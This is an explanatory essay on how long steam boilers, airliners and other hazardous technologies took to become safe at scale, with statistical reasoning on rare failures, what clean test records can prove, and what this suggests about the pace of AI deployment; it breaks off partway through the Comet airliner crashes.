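# From working demonstration to safe operation at scale: how long hazardous industries took, and what their record suggests for AI

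## What the gap is and how its length can be measured

The lab-to-scale gap is the time between a technology's first working demonstration and its routine wide use with a low, stable rate of serious accidents. Steam boilers, airliners, nuclear reactors, chemical plants, the polio vaccine and anaesthesia took very different lengths of time to cross this gap, and driverless cars are crossing it now. In each case, engineers, doctors or regulators had to find out what went wrong as use spread and build institutions that could correct it. How long they took is relevant to how fast companies should deploy artificial intelligence (AI).

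A demonstration shows that a thing can work. Safe operation at scale means that it rarely fails badly when ordinary people operate it, which is much harder to achieve. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, put the difference in difficulty at "orders of magnitude". Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, described the work to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and each additional nine cuts failures to a tenth. Karpathy estimates that every nine takes about the same amount of work, so a system that looks nearly finished in a demonstration may have most of the work ahead of it. This is a rule of thumb drawn mainly from one product, and nobody has measured it across industries.

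### Why wide use brings out new failures

The simplest cause of the gap is the number of uses. Expected failures equal the number of uses multiplied by the probability of failure in each, so a fault too rare to appear in a trial can appear daily in service. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large computer systems in which about a third of the faults caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. No test team could wait that long, but with 5,000 machines in service, each of these faults would cause an error about once a year. The difference in scale between testing and use is even greater for AI language models. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions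 a day.

Conditions also vary more in service than in a trial. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a program's reliability depends on its environment, so the same operating system can run well at one site and badly at another. Testers sample the conditions they have thought of. Bandana Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two widely used sets of AI safety test prompts with 9,089 queries from real users. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Some of that difference is deliberate, because such tests are meant to imitate attackers and the real queries came from ordinary traffic. But the tests therefore leave ordinary traffic largely untested.

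A new system's first operators are usually its designers or people they have trained. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks (2025) advised readers to laugh at two-year forecasts based on a barely working demonstration with "PhD students baby-sitting it behind the scenes". *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when laypeople use a system. Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given ten medical scenarios directly. The researchers then gave the same scenarios to 1,298 members of the British public. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and a control group, most of whom relied on web searches or their own knowledge, did better. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers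 read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information. Other users received a correct suggestion but did not include it in their answer. Newer models have overtaken these three and may be better at getting information from their users. The most important finding for testing is that neither medical exam questions nor simulated patients predicted the failures.

A system can behave differently when it becomes larger or more interconnected, even if its design stays the same. A large reactor has less surface for each litre of contents than a laboratory flask, so it loses heat less easily. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until 15 January 1990, when trouble in one AT&T switch set off crashes in others across the long-distance network. Years of good service from individual switches had given little warning that failures could spread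 between them.

### What a clean test record can show

Suppose testers run a system n times and see no failures. If the trials are independent and each has probability p of failure, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%, so it solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/n once n exceeds about 30. This approximation is called the rule of three.

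In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues brought the rule to the attention of surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. They applied it to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The largest series was still compatible with a risk of 4 in 1,000, and the smallest with 12 in 100.

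If a system completes 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000. The trials therefore do not rule out a rate that would produce 300,000 failures over a billion uses.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
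| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

Each further nine therefore takes ten times as many clean trials to show, even if Karpathy is right that it takes no more work to build. The 300,000 is an upper limit, and the true number could be far lower, even zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a 2002 article in *The American Statistician*, cautions that such limits can backfire when analysts use them in later calculations to be conservative. It recommends combining the clean record with what else analysts know about the system.

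The rule also depends on assumptions that testers can seldom guarantee. One is that the trials are independent. Test prompts written from the same template tend to pass or fail together, and by Kaur's formula 520 prompts in families of 25, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, carry about as much information as 150 independent ones. The trials must also resemble real use, because a clean result on one mix of tasks sets no limit on the failure rate in a different mix. The system has to stay the same too, because, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out, tests support a reliability claim only for the version of the software that was tested. A repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes, so strictly the count starts again after every fix. Finally, the testers must recognise failures, which is easy with a burst boiler and much harder with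 plausible but wrong medical advice.

Littlewood and Strigini applied this reasoning to very high reliability and concluded that testing alone cannot establish it. Their main example was the requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at a rate of one in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. If an observer starts with no opinion about a system and sees it run for a given number of hours without failure, the observer can infer only an even chance that it will run that long again without failure. Establishing an even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of testing without failure, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine or 114 years on a thousand.

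Littlewood and Strigini also examined other kinds of evidence and found each useful but insufficient. Debugging brings diminishing returns because the most frequent faults are found first. In the records of one command and control system, total test time increased nearly twelvefold while the expected time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. A development method with a perfect record has usually been used on too few projects for that record to be strong evidence. After ten successes in ten projects, an observer with no prior opinion should still give the next one a one in twelve chance of falling short. A mathematical proof covers a description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining all this evidence helps, but by much less than the several orders of magnitude required. Even if designers achieved such reliability, they wrote, nobody would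 know it until the product had been used a great deal.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier argument, Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt was now whether the simulator, and the program that judges its results, could be trusted. They also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit for all systems. The mileage needed to prove a driverless car safe by driving alone can be impractically large, so *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which uses such cars as its example, offers a way to combine test results with evidence from design.

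Jones and colleagues developed a partial workaround for language models. They estimated how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, even when it had not yet done so, and extrapolated from the riskiest queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This improves forecasting, but going from a thousand test queries to billions of uses requires a far larger extrapolation, and the method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same source.

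Engineers can also design systems so that no single part has to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cited British nuclear guidelines under which assessors could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. This limit pushed designers towards separate backup systems. Even so, some evidence about a new technology's safety can come only from public use.

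### Four dates

Comparing industries requires the same markers for each. Four dates are enough to trace the gap:

1. The first working demonstration.
2. The first routine public use, when people outside the project can obtain the product or service as a matter of course.
3. The first effective safety institution, meaning a body, code or reporting system that changed what operators did.
4. The point at which the accident rate had fallen to about a tenth of its early level.

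The one-tenth mark is a convention, equivalent to one of Karpathy's nines. An industry that killed a large share of its customers at the start may still be dangerous when it reaches the mark, and a tenfold fall may never appear in an industry that began with few accidents. The early accident rate is also often uncertain, because new industries have few uses to count and poor records of failures.

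The choice of start and end dates can change the measured gap by decades. When Patel asked why self-driving had taken ten years, Karpathy disputed both dates. He traced the first demonstrations to a truck at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986, and remembered a faultless ride in an early Waymo car in about 2014. He also said the end had not been reached in 2025, because it would mean self-driving on such a scale that people no longer need a driving licence. Measured to 2025, the gap is about ten years from the Waymo ride or about forty from the truck, but by Karpathy's definition of the end it is still open.

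Researchers who study the spread of energy technologies face the same difficulty. Gross and colleagues (2018) found so many competing definitions of the stages of innovation that they wrote their own definition of "widespread commercialisation" before measuring anything. The technologies they examined took from 20 to almost 70 years to get from invention to that stage. Their definition is based on a level of deployment, and a product can sell widely while it is still hurting people, so these figures don't show how long the technologies took to become safe.

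### Rates, totals and two kinds of time

An accident rate is the number of serious accidents or deaths divided by exposure, the amount of use, measured in units such as flights, miles, reactor-years, doses or operations. The choice of divisor can change the result greatly, as it does for American road deaths. According to the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*, deaths per 10,000 vehicles fell by 95% between 1913 and 2023. Deaths per 100 million miles fell by 93% from 1923, the first year with a mileage estimate, so both rates have passed the one-tenth mark. Deaths per 100,000 people peaked at 30.8 in 1937 and have since fallen by only 56%, to 13.4. Mileage is the best measure of exposure for road travel, while deaths per person measure the burden on the country as a whole.

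Total deaths can rise while the rate falls. The United States had about 129 million people in 1937 and about 335 million in 2023, so the population rates just given work out at roughly 39,700 deaths in 1937 and 44,900 in 2023. Deaths rose even though each person's risk more than halved. In a young industry, use can easily grow faster than safety improves. If the rate drops to a tenth while use grows a hundredfold, ten times as many people die each year. The rate is the better guide to whether an industry has learned to operate safely, while the total measures how much harm it does in the meantime.

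The gap can also be measured in either calendar time or exposure time, meaning accumulated use. A machine used 100 times a day takes 82 years to reach three million uses, while a service used a million times a day takes three days. Patel made a similar comparison with human drivers. On Patel's figures, a driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles, or seven years. A coding agent working without pause would do the equivalent amount of work in much less time. A fifty-year gap in a slow-growing industry may therefore represent less experience than a popular AI service gathers in weeks, so its length in years does not apply directly to AI.

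Faster exposure reveals faults sooner, but people still need time to investigate them, agree on a remedy and put it in place. The harm done in that interval, counted in failures, is the failure rate multiplied by the uses per day and the number of days the correction takes. A fault that strikes once in 100,000 uses and takes a year to correct causes about four failures at 1,000 uses a day and 36,500 at 10 million uses a day.

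### The learning cycle

The learning cycle is the sequence of steps that leads from a failure to safer practice. It can start with an accident, a near miss (an event that could have caused serious harm but did not), or a precursor (a milder event with the same cause as a later accident). Someone has to notice the event and report it where others can compare it with similar cases. An investigator then establishes the cause. An independent investigator, one that neither ran nor licensed the system, has less reason to protect past decisions. Publishing the finding lets other operators look for the same fault. Regulators or designers change a rule or a design, and operators adopt the change, which may mean retraining staff or replacing equipment. Later accident figures show whether the remedy worked. If the finding stays inside one company, or operators do not put the new rule into practice,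 the same accident can happen again elsewhere.

RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants, went through the whole cycle. American regulators licensed it in 1998. Its trials had recorded a few cases of intussusception, in which one section of the bowel slides into the next, too few to establish a link. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, the package insert still listed the condition as a possible side effect, and a search term for it was added to the national database of vaccine reports. Less than a year after the vaccine's introduction, 15 reports in that database led to a suspension, and a national study then confirmed an increased risk. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) puts the harm at about one additional case for every 10,000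 infants vaccinated.

Correcting the design took much longer than stopping the harm. By the rule of three, researchers must observe 30,000 infants without a case to exclude a risk of 1 in 10,000. Intussusception also occurs naturally, so they needed a comparison group too. Merck tested its own rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, on about 70,000 infants in 11 countries. The planners estimated that the minimum of 60,000 infants would yield only about eight cases, and to pass, the vaccine needed an upper bound on its risk of no more than ten times the normal risk. Heyse and colleagues, most of them Merck employees, wrote that "a single study can never prove the absence of risk". *Rotavirus Vaccines* reports eight years of further research between RotaShield's withdrawal and the licensing of its successors. *Childhood Intussusception* reports that once the successors were in wide use, monitoring in several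 countries found one or two additional cases per 100,000 infants, a risk that the large trials had been too small to detect.

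## Steam boilers: a century from high pressure to a common code

James Watt's steam engines, which British manufacturers began to install in about 1780, put little strain on their boilers. They condensed steam to create a vacuum, so atmospheric pressure did much of the work. Steam at higher pressure could push a piston without a condenser, which gave more power from a cheaper engine. Watt opposed high-pressure steam because he expected the boilers to explode. He and his partner Matthew Boulton kept to between 5 and 15 pounds per square inch (psi), according to Leveson's *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (1992; reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021). Their patent expired in 1800, and Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States designed high-pressure engines almost simultaneously. Trevithick's 1804 locomotive ran at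 about 50 psi, according to Thomson's short history of pressure vessels, *Learning from Ignorance* (2013).

By then one high-pressure boiler had exploded, at Greenwich on 8 September 1803. According to a history of steam power quoted in *Why programs fail and get hacked* (Yodaiken, 2005), the boy trained to run the engine had gone off to catch eels, and a labourer stopped it without releasing the safety valve. Trevithick complained that Boulton and Watt were exaggerating the accident in newspapers and private letters. Their campaign delayed the use of high-pressure steam in England but did not stop it. High-pressure engines soon became standard on the Mississippi and Ohio rivers, because steamboats there needed light, powerful engines to work against strong currents in shallow water.

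### How a boiler fails

Steam pressure stretches the boiler's shell. In a cylinder, the stress is roughly the pressure multiplied by the radius and divided by the thickness of the plate. A typical western steamboat boiler was 42 inches across, with quarter-inch iron walls. At a steam pressure of 10 psi, the stress in its walls was about 840 psi, and at 150 psi it was about 12,600 psi. If corrosion ate away half the thickness, the stress doubled, although the pressure gauge showed no change.

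Most of the destructive force in a boiler explosion comes from the water. Under pressure, water stays liquid well above its normal boiling point. When the shell tears, the pressure drops and much of the water turns to steam at once. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008), a study of American steamboat regulation, reports that a cubic foot of boiling water at 60 to 70 psi held as much energy as a pound of gunpowder. When two of the four boilers on the steamboat *Knoxville* exploded at New Orleans in December 1850, the blast threw the other two in opposite directions. One passed through the cabin of a neighbouring boat and landed in the ladies' cabin of another.

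The English engineer Edward Marten, who worked for a company that inspected and insured boilers, collected records of 1,046 explosions, which had killed 4,076 people. Marten, in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*, sorted them by supposed cause in a paper first read in 1866:

| Supposed cause | Explosions |
|---|---|
| Wear, corrosion or deteriorated plates and rivets | 145 |
| Excess pressure, including wedged or weighted safety valves | 137 |
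| Faulty construction or neglected repairs | 125 |
| Collapse of internal tubes | 119 |
| Low water, scale or bad setting | 114 |
| Outside causes, such as lightning | 9 |
| Uncertain | 397 |

Marten warned that many of these attributions were no doubt wrong. If they are even roughly right, each cause accounted for less than a quarter of the classified explosions, so no single device could have prevented most of them.

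Low water was a particular danger on steamboats. Hot gases from the fire passed through flues inside the boiler, and the surrounding water kept the iron cool. On western boats only about an inch of water covered the flues, compared with about 14 inches in a locomotive. The pumps that refilled the boiler ran off the main engine, so they stopped when the boat stopped, while the fire kept burning. The water level then fell, and the exposed iron overheated and weakened. Most explosions therefore happened at or near docks.

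Poor materials and repairs added to the danger. Some manufacturers stamped inferior iron with false quality marks. Some boilers were so thin that their sides visibly moved in and out as the engine's valves opened and closed. In April 1865 workmen at Vicksburg cut a bulging section from a boiler of the steamboat *Sultana* and riveted a thinner plate in its place. The repair took about thirty hours. The boat, which could legally carry 376 passengers, left with probably more than 2,000 people aboard. Three days later its boiler exploded, and more than 1,500 people died. The official inquiry blamed the repair, low water and water sloshing in the boilers.

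Safety valves were meant to prevent excess pressure, but operators often disabled them. In Britain it was not unusual for operators to place bricks on the valves, and one factory inspector doubted whether one engine man in ten understood the pressure he was working at. River engineers habitually disabled the valves to keep extra steam at hand, because a boat that lost power in a fast current could strike rocks or another vessel. Designers had assumed that owners and operators would use the equipment as intended. They also relied on lead plugs meant to melt if a boiler overheated, before anyone properly understood what happened inside a boiler.

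### The British toll

The best early British figures cover stationary boilers on land. They come from a parliamentary committee of 1870 and appear in Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*.

| Decade | Recorded explosions | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–09 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 1810–19 | 12 | 52 | 36 |
| 1820–29 | 13 | 28 | 21 |
| 1830–39 | 42 | 77 | 118 |
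| 1840–49 | 104 | 209 | 338 |
| 1850–59 | 248 | 486 | 588 |
| 1860–69 | 483 | 710 | 926 |

Bartrip cautions that the figures for the first half of the century are almost certainly considerably too low, so the increase partly reflects better recording, as well as the spread of steam power. Recorded deaths grew faster than the horsepower of stationary engines between about 1840 and 1869, which suggests that the risk was also rising, although better recording could produce the same pattern.

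Witnesses told the committee that Britain had between 100,000 and 200,000 boilers. An average of 48 explosions a year were recorded in the 1860s, or about one for every 2,000 to 4,000 boilers. Most owners could neglect their boilers for decades without an accident, so their own experience gave them little reason to change.

### The Franklin Institute experiments

In 1830 the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis, killing some 60 people. The American government then paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science. Historians consider this the first federal research grant. Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, tested possible causes of explosions, sometimes by blowing up boilers in a quarry.

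The experiments disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. They also contradicted the theory that cold water injected into overheated steam flashed into vapour and burst the boiler. The more water the team injected, the more the pressure fell. The team also showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure. This suggested that explosions came from weak boilers and gradual overpressure, both of which people could prevent, rather than from mysterious forces.

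The findings spread slowly. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that the print run was only 500 copies, besides the instalments in the institute's journal, and that few people on the rivers knew of the report. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts. But on the day the *Knoxville* exploded, its engineer had refused to buy a pamphlet on explosions, saying that he understood his business. In 1866, thirty years after the experiments ended, a jury in Leicester still blamed an explosion on gases formed from steam. Marten thought the real cause was a manhole that had weakened the shell.

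### Did federal law make steamboats safer?

Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Local judges appointed inspectors, but the law gave the inspectors no criteria for assessing a boiler. Their only income was the $5 the owner paid for each inspection, and many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent.

The Act of 1852 was much stronger. It created a federal Steamboat Inspection Service whose staff licensed engineers and tested boilers every year at one and a half times their working pressure. They used water, which hardly compresses, so a weak boiler would leak or split without exploding. Each boat also had to carry a safety valve in a locked case, so nobody could weigh it down.

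In his 1966 article "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power", the historian John G. Burke presented this as increasingly enlightened federal law replacing a failed, unregulated system. Langlois and colleagues tested that account with new estimates of explosions and traffic on the western rivers. They concluded that boilers had been getting steadily safer per person-mile from the beginning, and that the 1852 Act sped up an existing trend. Their yearly figures are grouped into periods below, and each period's rate is the average of its yearly rates.

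| Years | Explosions a year | Deaths a year | Explosions per million person-miles | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–30 | 4.5 | 34 | 0.054 | 0.39 |
| 1831–38 | 8 | 92 | 0.020 | 0.21 |
| 1839–46 | 8 | 63 | 0.010 | 0.07 |
| 1847–51 | 14 | 163 | 0.009 | 0.10 |
| 1856–60 | 5 | 80 | 0.0018 | 0.03 |

The explosion rate fell thirtyfold over the whole period, about sixfold before the 1852 Act and about fivefold after it. But the number of explosions a year tripled between the first period and 1847–51 because traffic grew so fast.

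Nearly all of the fall in the explosion rate before the Act had happened by about 1840, so "steadily" overstates even the improvement in the rate. The rate then hardly changed for a decade, and deaths per person-mile were higher in 1847–51 than in 1839–46. By this measure, safety had indeed stopped improving when Congress acted. The rate also halved just after the 1838 law, but Langlois and colleagues found no statistically significant effect from that law, and its weak inspections make a large one unlikely.

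In a model that allowed for time, the age of the fleet and how heavily boats were loaded, the explosion rate was about 65% lower once the 1852 Act was in force. The earlier trend in explosion rates, projected forward, implies about 130 explosions between 1853 and 1860, compared with the 47 that occurred.

Other changes came at nearly the same time as the Act. Around 1850 boat owners adopted an independent pump that could feed the boiler while the boat was docked, which removed a major cause of low water. Glass water gauges and wrought-iron boiler ends also became common, and the Commissioner's report had just appeared. When Langlois and colleagues moved the assumed date of the change to 1848 or 1850, the effect was no longer significant, which favours the Act as the explanation. Even so, yearly figures for one river system cannot reliably separate the effects of events two or three years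 apart. Bernhardt reports that Denault, whose 1993 thesis was the source of the data, found no proof that the Inspection Service reduced deaths and injuries and gave more credit to research on the strength of boilers.

The 1825–30 rate also rests on only 27 explosions and the 1856–60 rate on 25, and the mileage given for 1830 repeats that of 1828. Without 1830, the overall fall is about 24-fold, so the main finding holds. A more serious limitation is that the series stops in 1860, before the *Sultana* exploded. A low rate of explosions did not rule out a catastrophe on a crowded boat, and the *Sultana* killed about half as many people in one night as all the explosions recorded on the western rivers in the 36 years of data.

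The 1852 Act probably prevented many explosions, as Burke believed, but craftsmen and boat operators had already removed much of the original risk. Not everything the new regulators did was useful. By 1855 the Treasury had put a device called the Evans Patent Safety Guard on hundreds of boats. It relied on an alloy that melted when the boiler overheated, and apparently worked badly. Engineers called the guards "intolerable nuisances", and their resistance ended the scheme by the early 1860s.

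### Private inspection in Britain

In 1817, a British parliamentary committee recommended boiler inspections for passenger steamships, but the government had no engineers to carry them out. Until the 1880s, the only official investigation of boiler accidents on land was the coroner's inquest, held only if somebody had died. Coroners could call expert witnesses but often had no money to pay them. Juries seldom understood boilers and usually returned a verdict of accidental death, which the engineer William Fairbairn complained that owners often took as permission to repeat their neglect. Two government departments each insisted that boilers were the other's responsibility.

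Fairbairn's answer was a private body, later called the Manchester Steam Users' Association, which began work in January 1855 with 271 members. Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler, and the association's inspectors examined their equipment and gave advice. One of its aims, in Fairbairn's words, was to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". It refused at first to insure boilers, arguing that insurance would make owners careless. But owners wanted insurance, and from 1859 rival companies offered it together with inspection. The association lost business and in 1864 introduced a guarantee that was effectively insurance.

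Insurance gave inspectors a financial reason to find faults but little power over owners. An insurer could refuse to renew a policy but could not shut down a dangerous boiler, and some rejected boilers stayed in use with disastrous results. Owners also disliked stopping production for an internal examination. In 1870 independent inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 boilers, under a fifth of the total. Inspected boilers had a good safety record, but witnesses suggested that the firms that paid for inspection were already careful, so that record doesn't show how much inspection helped.

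The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 required owners to report explosions to the Board of Trade, a government department, which could then order an inquiry. This gave Britain an investigator that did not run the boilers and could look into explosions in which nobody had died. The Act did not require inspection or qualified operators, partly because the private inspection companies had lobbied against compulsion.

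By then deaths were already falling. They averaged 71 a year in the 1860s and 31 a year from 1882 to 1885, while the number of boilers kept growing. Leveson reports only 14 deaths in 1905 and credits the enforcement of high standards. That explanation fits poorly with Bartrip's account, in which Parliament had still not made inspection compulsory. Bartrip points to better riveting, private inspection, more careful management, an 1880 law on employers' liability, and stronger steel, which began to replace wrought iron in 1865. The evidence does not show how much each contributed.

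### Hartford, Brockton and the American code

The 1852 Act did not cover boilers in American factories and locomotives. In 1866, the year after the *Sultana* disaster, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought combined inspection and insurance to the United States. The company counted explosions and also defects, which owners could fix before they might cause an accident. One tally in the January 1890 issue of its journal, *The Locomotive*, lists 8,746 defects its inspectors had found, including overloaded safety valves, burned plates and boilers without pressure gauges.

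Inspection had limits, though, because nineteenth-century inspectors relied on their eyes. The dyes that reveal fine surface cracks came into use only in the 1940s. *American Machinist* described a well-made, well-kept boiler that exploded at its usual pressure of 90 pounds, killing a Hartford inspector who had been in the room for no more than five minutes.

On 20 March 1905 an old boiler at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, exploded while in use as a substitute for a newer one. It shot up through the building and started a fire, and 58 people died. An inspector had examined it the previous December, and investigators blamed a hidden defect. Another boiler exploded at a shoe factory in nearby Lynn in December 1906. A five-member Board of Boiler Rules then drew up the country's strictest regulations, which Massachusetts adopted in 1908. The regulations did not end accidents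 immediately. In December 1910 a boiler at an ice company near Pittsfield, Massachusetts, exploded and killed 17 people, according to US Deadly Events' *Boiler explosion, Morewood Lake Ice Company, south of Pittsfield, MA*.

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) formed a committee in 1911 to write a boiler code that could apply everywhere. The society issued the code in 1914 and published it in 1915. Manufacturers had previously designed boilers as they saw fit. The code set requirements for new boilers based on what engineers had learned from accidents. It defined a boiler's maximum working pressure, set a minimum distance between rows of rivets and specified how much steam relief valves had to be able to release. Engineers wrote the rules, and most American states and Canadian provinces later made them law.

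No single published series seems to cover American boiler deaths from the nineteenth century to the present, but separate counts show a large fall. According to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, the Hartford company recorded 170 explosions and 259 deaths in 1880. Explosions killed 383 people in 1905. ACHR News' *Boiler accident reports to err is human* reports that boilers and other pressure vessels killed 127 people from 1992 to 2001, or about 13 a year. Allowing for population growth, an American's risk of dying in such an accident fell about a hundredfold between 1905 and the 1990s. Thomson reproduces a graph, without yearly figures, that shows the American explosion rate falling almost to zero by about 1970, even though working pressures had risen greatly. Better steel, welding, crack detection and an understanding of how metal fractures all contributed to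 the decline, along with the code.

Old kinds of failure could still recur. The Interstate Commerce Commission's *Report No. 3489* (1952) traced a locomotive explosion that killed four people in Colorado to low water, a danger river engineers had known about for more than a century. After a steam locomotive's firebox exploded in Pennsylvania in 1995, the NTSB, the federal transport accident investigator, found that the people maintaining it lacked the specialised knowledge the work required. By then few people worked with steam locomotives, and some of the expertise had been lost.

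### The four dates

The dates differ greatly between uses of the same technology.

| | Western steamboats | British land boilers | American land boilers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First working demonstration | 1800–04 | 1800–04 | 1800–04 |
| First routine public use | 1810s | Early 1800s | Before 1850 |
| First effective safety institution | 1852 | 1855, for a minority of boilers | 1866, for insured boilers |
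| Accident rate down to a tenth | 1853 | Probably by 1905 | Between 1905 and 1970 |

The steamboat date is the firmest. From 1853 the explosion rate stayed below a tenth of its 1825–30 average. People travelled about 20 billion miles on the western rivers between 1825 and 1853. The true early rate is unknown because the figures start after the first boats had been running for years. The British date depends on the assumption that the number of boilers at least doubled between the 1860s and 1905, because deaths fell only fivefold. The surviving counts for American land boilers give only a wide range of dates. Steamboats took about half a century to make this improvement and land boilers took a century or more, although both relied on the same physics and many of the same materials. Steamboats had a national inspection service more than fifty years before Massachusetts wrote its boiler rules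 for factories.

### Leveson's comparison with software

In the early 1990s, when engineers were beginning to let computers control dangerous machinery, Leveson argued that software was at a stage similar to that of early high-pressure boilers. Engines had improved faster than the boilers that supplied them, and computer hardware was now improving faster than the methods for writing reliable software. Both industries had too few skilled people, and investigators tended to blame operators for errors that the design had made likely.

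Leveson also saw a parallel in software to the safety valves and lead plugs that had worked less well than their inventors hoped. Some aircraft makers had several teams write the same program separately and let the computer follow the majority answer. This protects against errors only if the versions fail independently, and experiments had cast doubt on that assumption. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, had removed its mechanical safety locks and relied on software instead. Leveson counts seven accidents involving massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, after which the company added physical safety devices to the machine.

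Leveson recommended the example of the electrical inventor Elihu Thomson over that of Watt, whose opposition to high-pressure steam had only delayed it. Thomson responded to the dangers of high-voltage current by designing safety devices and arguing that they would help sell the product. Leveson wanted software engineers to keep critical programs simple, test their own methods scientifically and set standards of competence before governments did. But critics blamed Britain's strict electrical regulations for slowing the spread of electricity, while British engineers replied that America's faster growth had come with more accidents.

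The comparison between boilers and software is weakest for the pressure test, which was boiler inspectors' best tool. A boiler that holds one and a half times its working pressure will normally hold any lower pressure on the same day, so a single test covers a whole range of conditions. Software has no equivalent test, because a program that handles a heavy load correctly can still fail on an unusual input under a light one. Boilers also wear out, while software fails mainly because of mistakes in its design. Unlike a cracked plate in one boiler, these mistakes are present in every copy of a program, although its maker may also be able to correct every copy at once.

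## Airliners: how investigation and reporting made flying safe

Orville and Wilbur Wright made the first controlled, powered flight in December 1903. Fifteen years later flying was still extremely dangerous, as American airmail records show. Army pilots began a regular service on 15 May 1918, and civilian pilots working for the Post Office Department took over that August. The department hired some 200 pilots through 1925, according to USPS's *List of Airmail Pilots Employed by the Post Office Department*. The postal service's staff magazine, USPS Link, counts 34 pilot deaths while the department ran the routes, or about one for every six pilots hired. The Los Angeles Times' *Daredevils Flew by the Seat of Their Pants* (1993) counts 43 deaths between 1918 and 1927, including mechanics. It also reports 6,500 forced landings in the first five years, or three to four a day.

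As with steamboats, flying had begun to get safer before Congress acted. Postal pilots flew all of 1922 without a fatal accident, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and cockpit instruments, ground beacons and lighted emergency fields later made night flying routine. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 then gave the Department of Commerce the power to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. Aviation companies supported the law because they believed the public would not fly without it. American aviation had a national safety regulator 23 years after the first flight, before most of the country's airlines had much interest in carrying passengers.

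Accidents were still frequent just after the Second World War, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, an industry safety body. They fell markedly within a few years as airlines adopted wartime advances such as radar and pressurised cabins. The first jet airliner depended more heavily on a pressurised cabin than any earlier aircraft.

### The Comet

The British manufacturer de Havilland began designing the Comet in 1946 and flew a prototype in July 1949. The aircraft cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as its rivals. To keep passengers comfortable, its cabin was pressurized to as much as 8.25 psi above the outside air, about 50% more than usual. The cabin stretched slightly on every climb and relaxed on every descent. Repeated stretching can cause metal fatigue, in which a small crack forms and lengthens even though the metal could easily bear the same load once.

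De Havilland knew it was going beyond previous experience and tested the cabin heavily. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) records that British and international rules required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent deformation. De Havilland tested to twice the working pressure. The company and the Air Registration Board, which set British airworthiness requirements, believed that a cabin undamaged by such a test would not fail from fatigue in service.

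The British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) carried its first Comet passengers on 2 May 1952. Exactly a year later a Comet broke up in a storm near Calcutta, killing 43 people, and an Indian inquiry blamed the weather or the pilot's handling of it. On 10 January 1954 another, known from its registration as Yoke Peter, broke up in good weather near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board.

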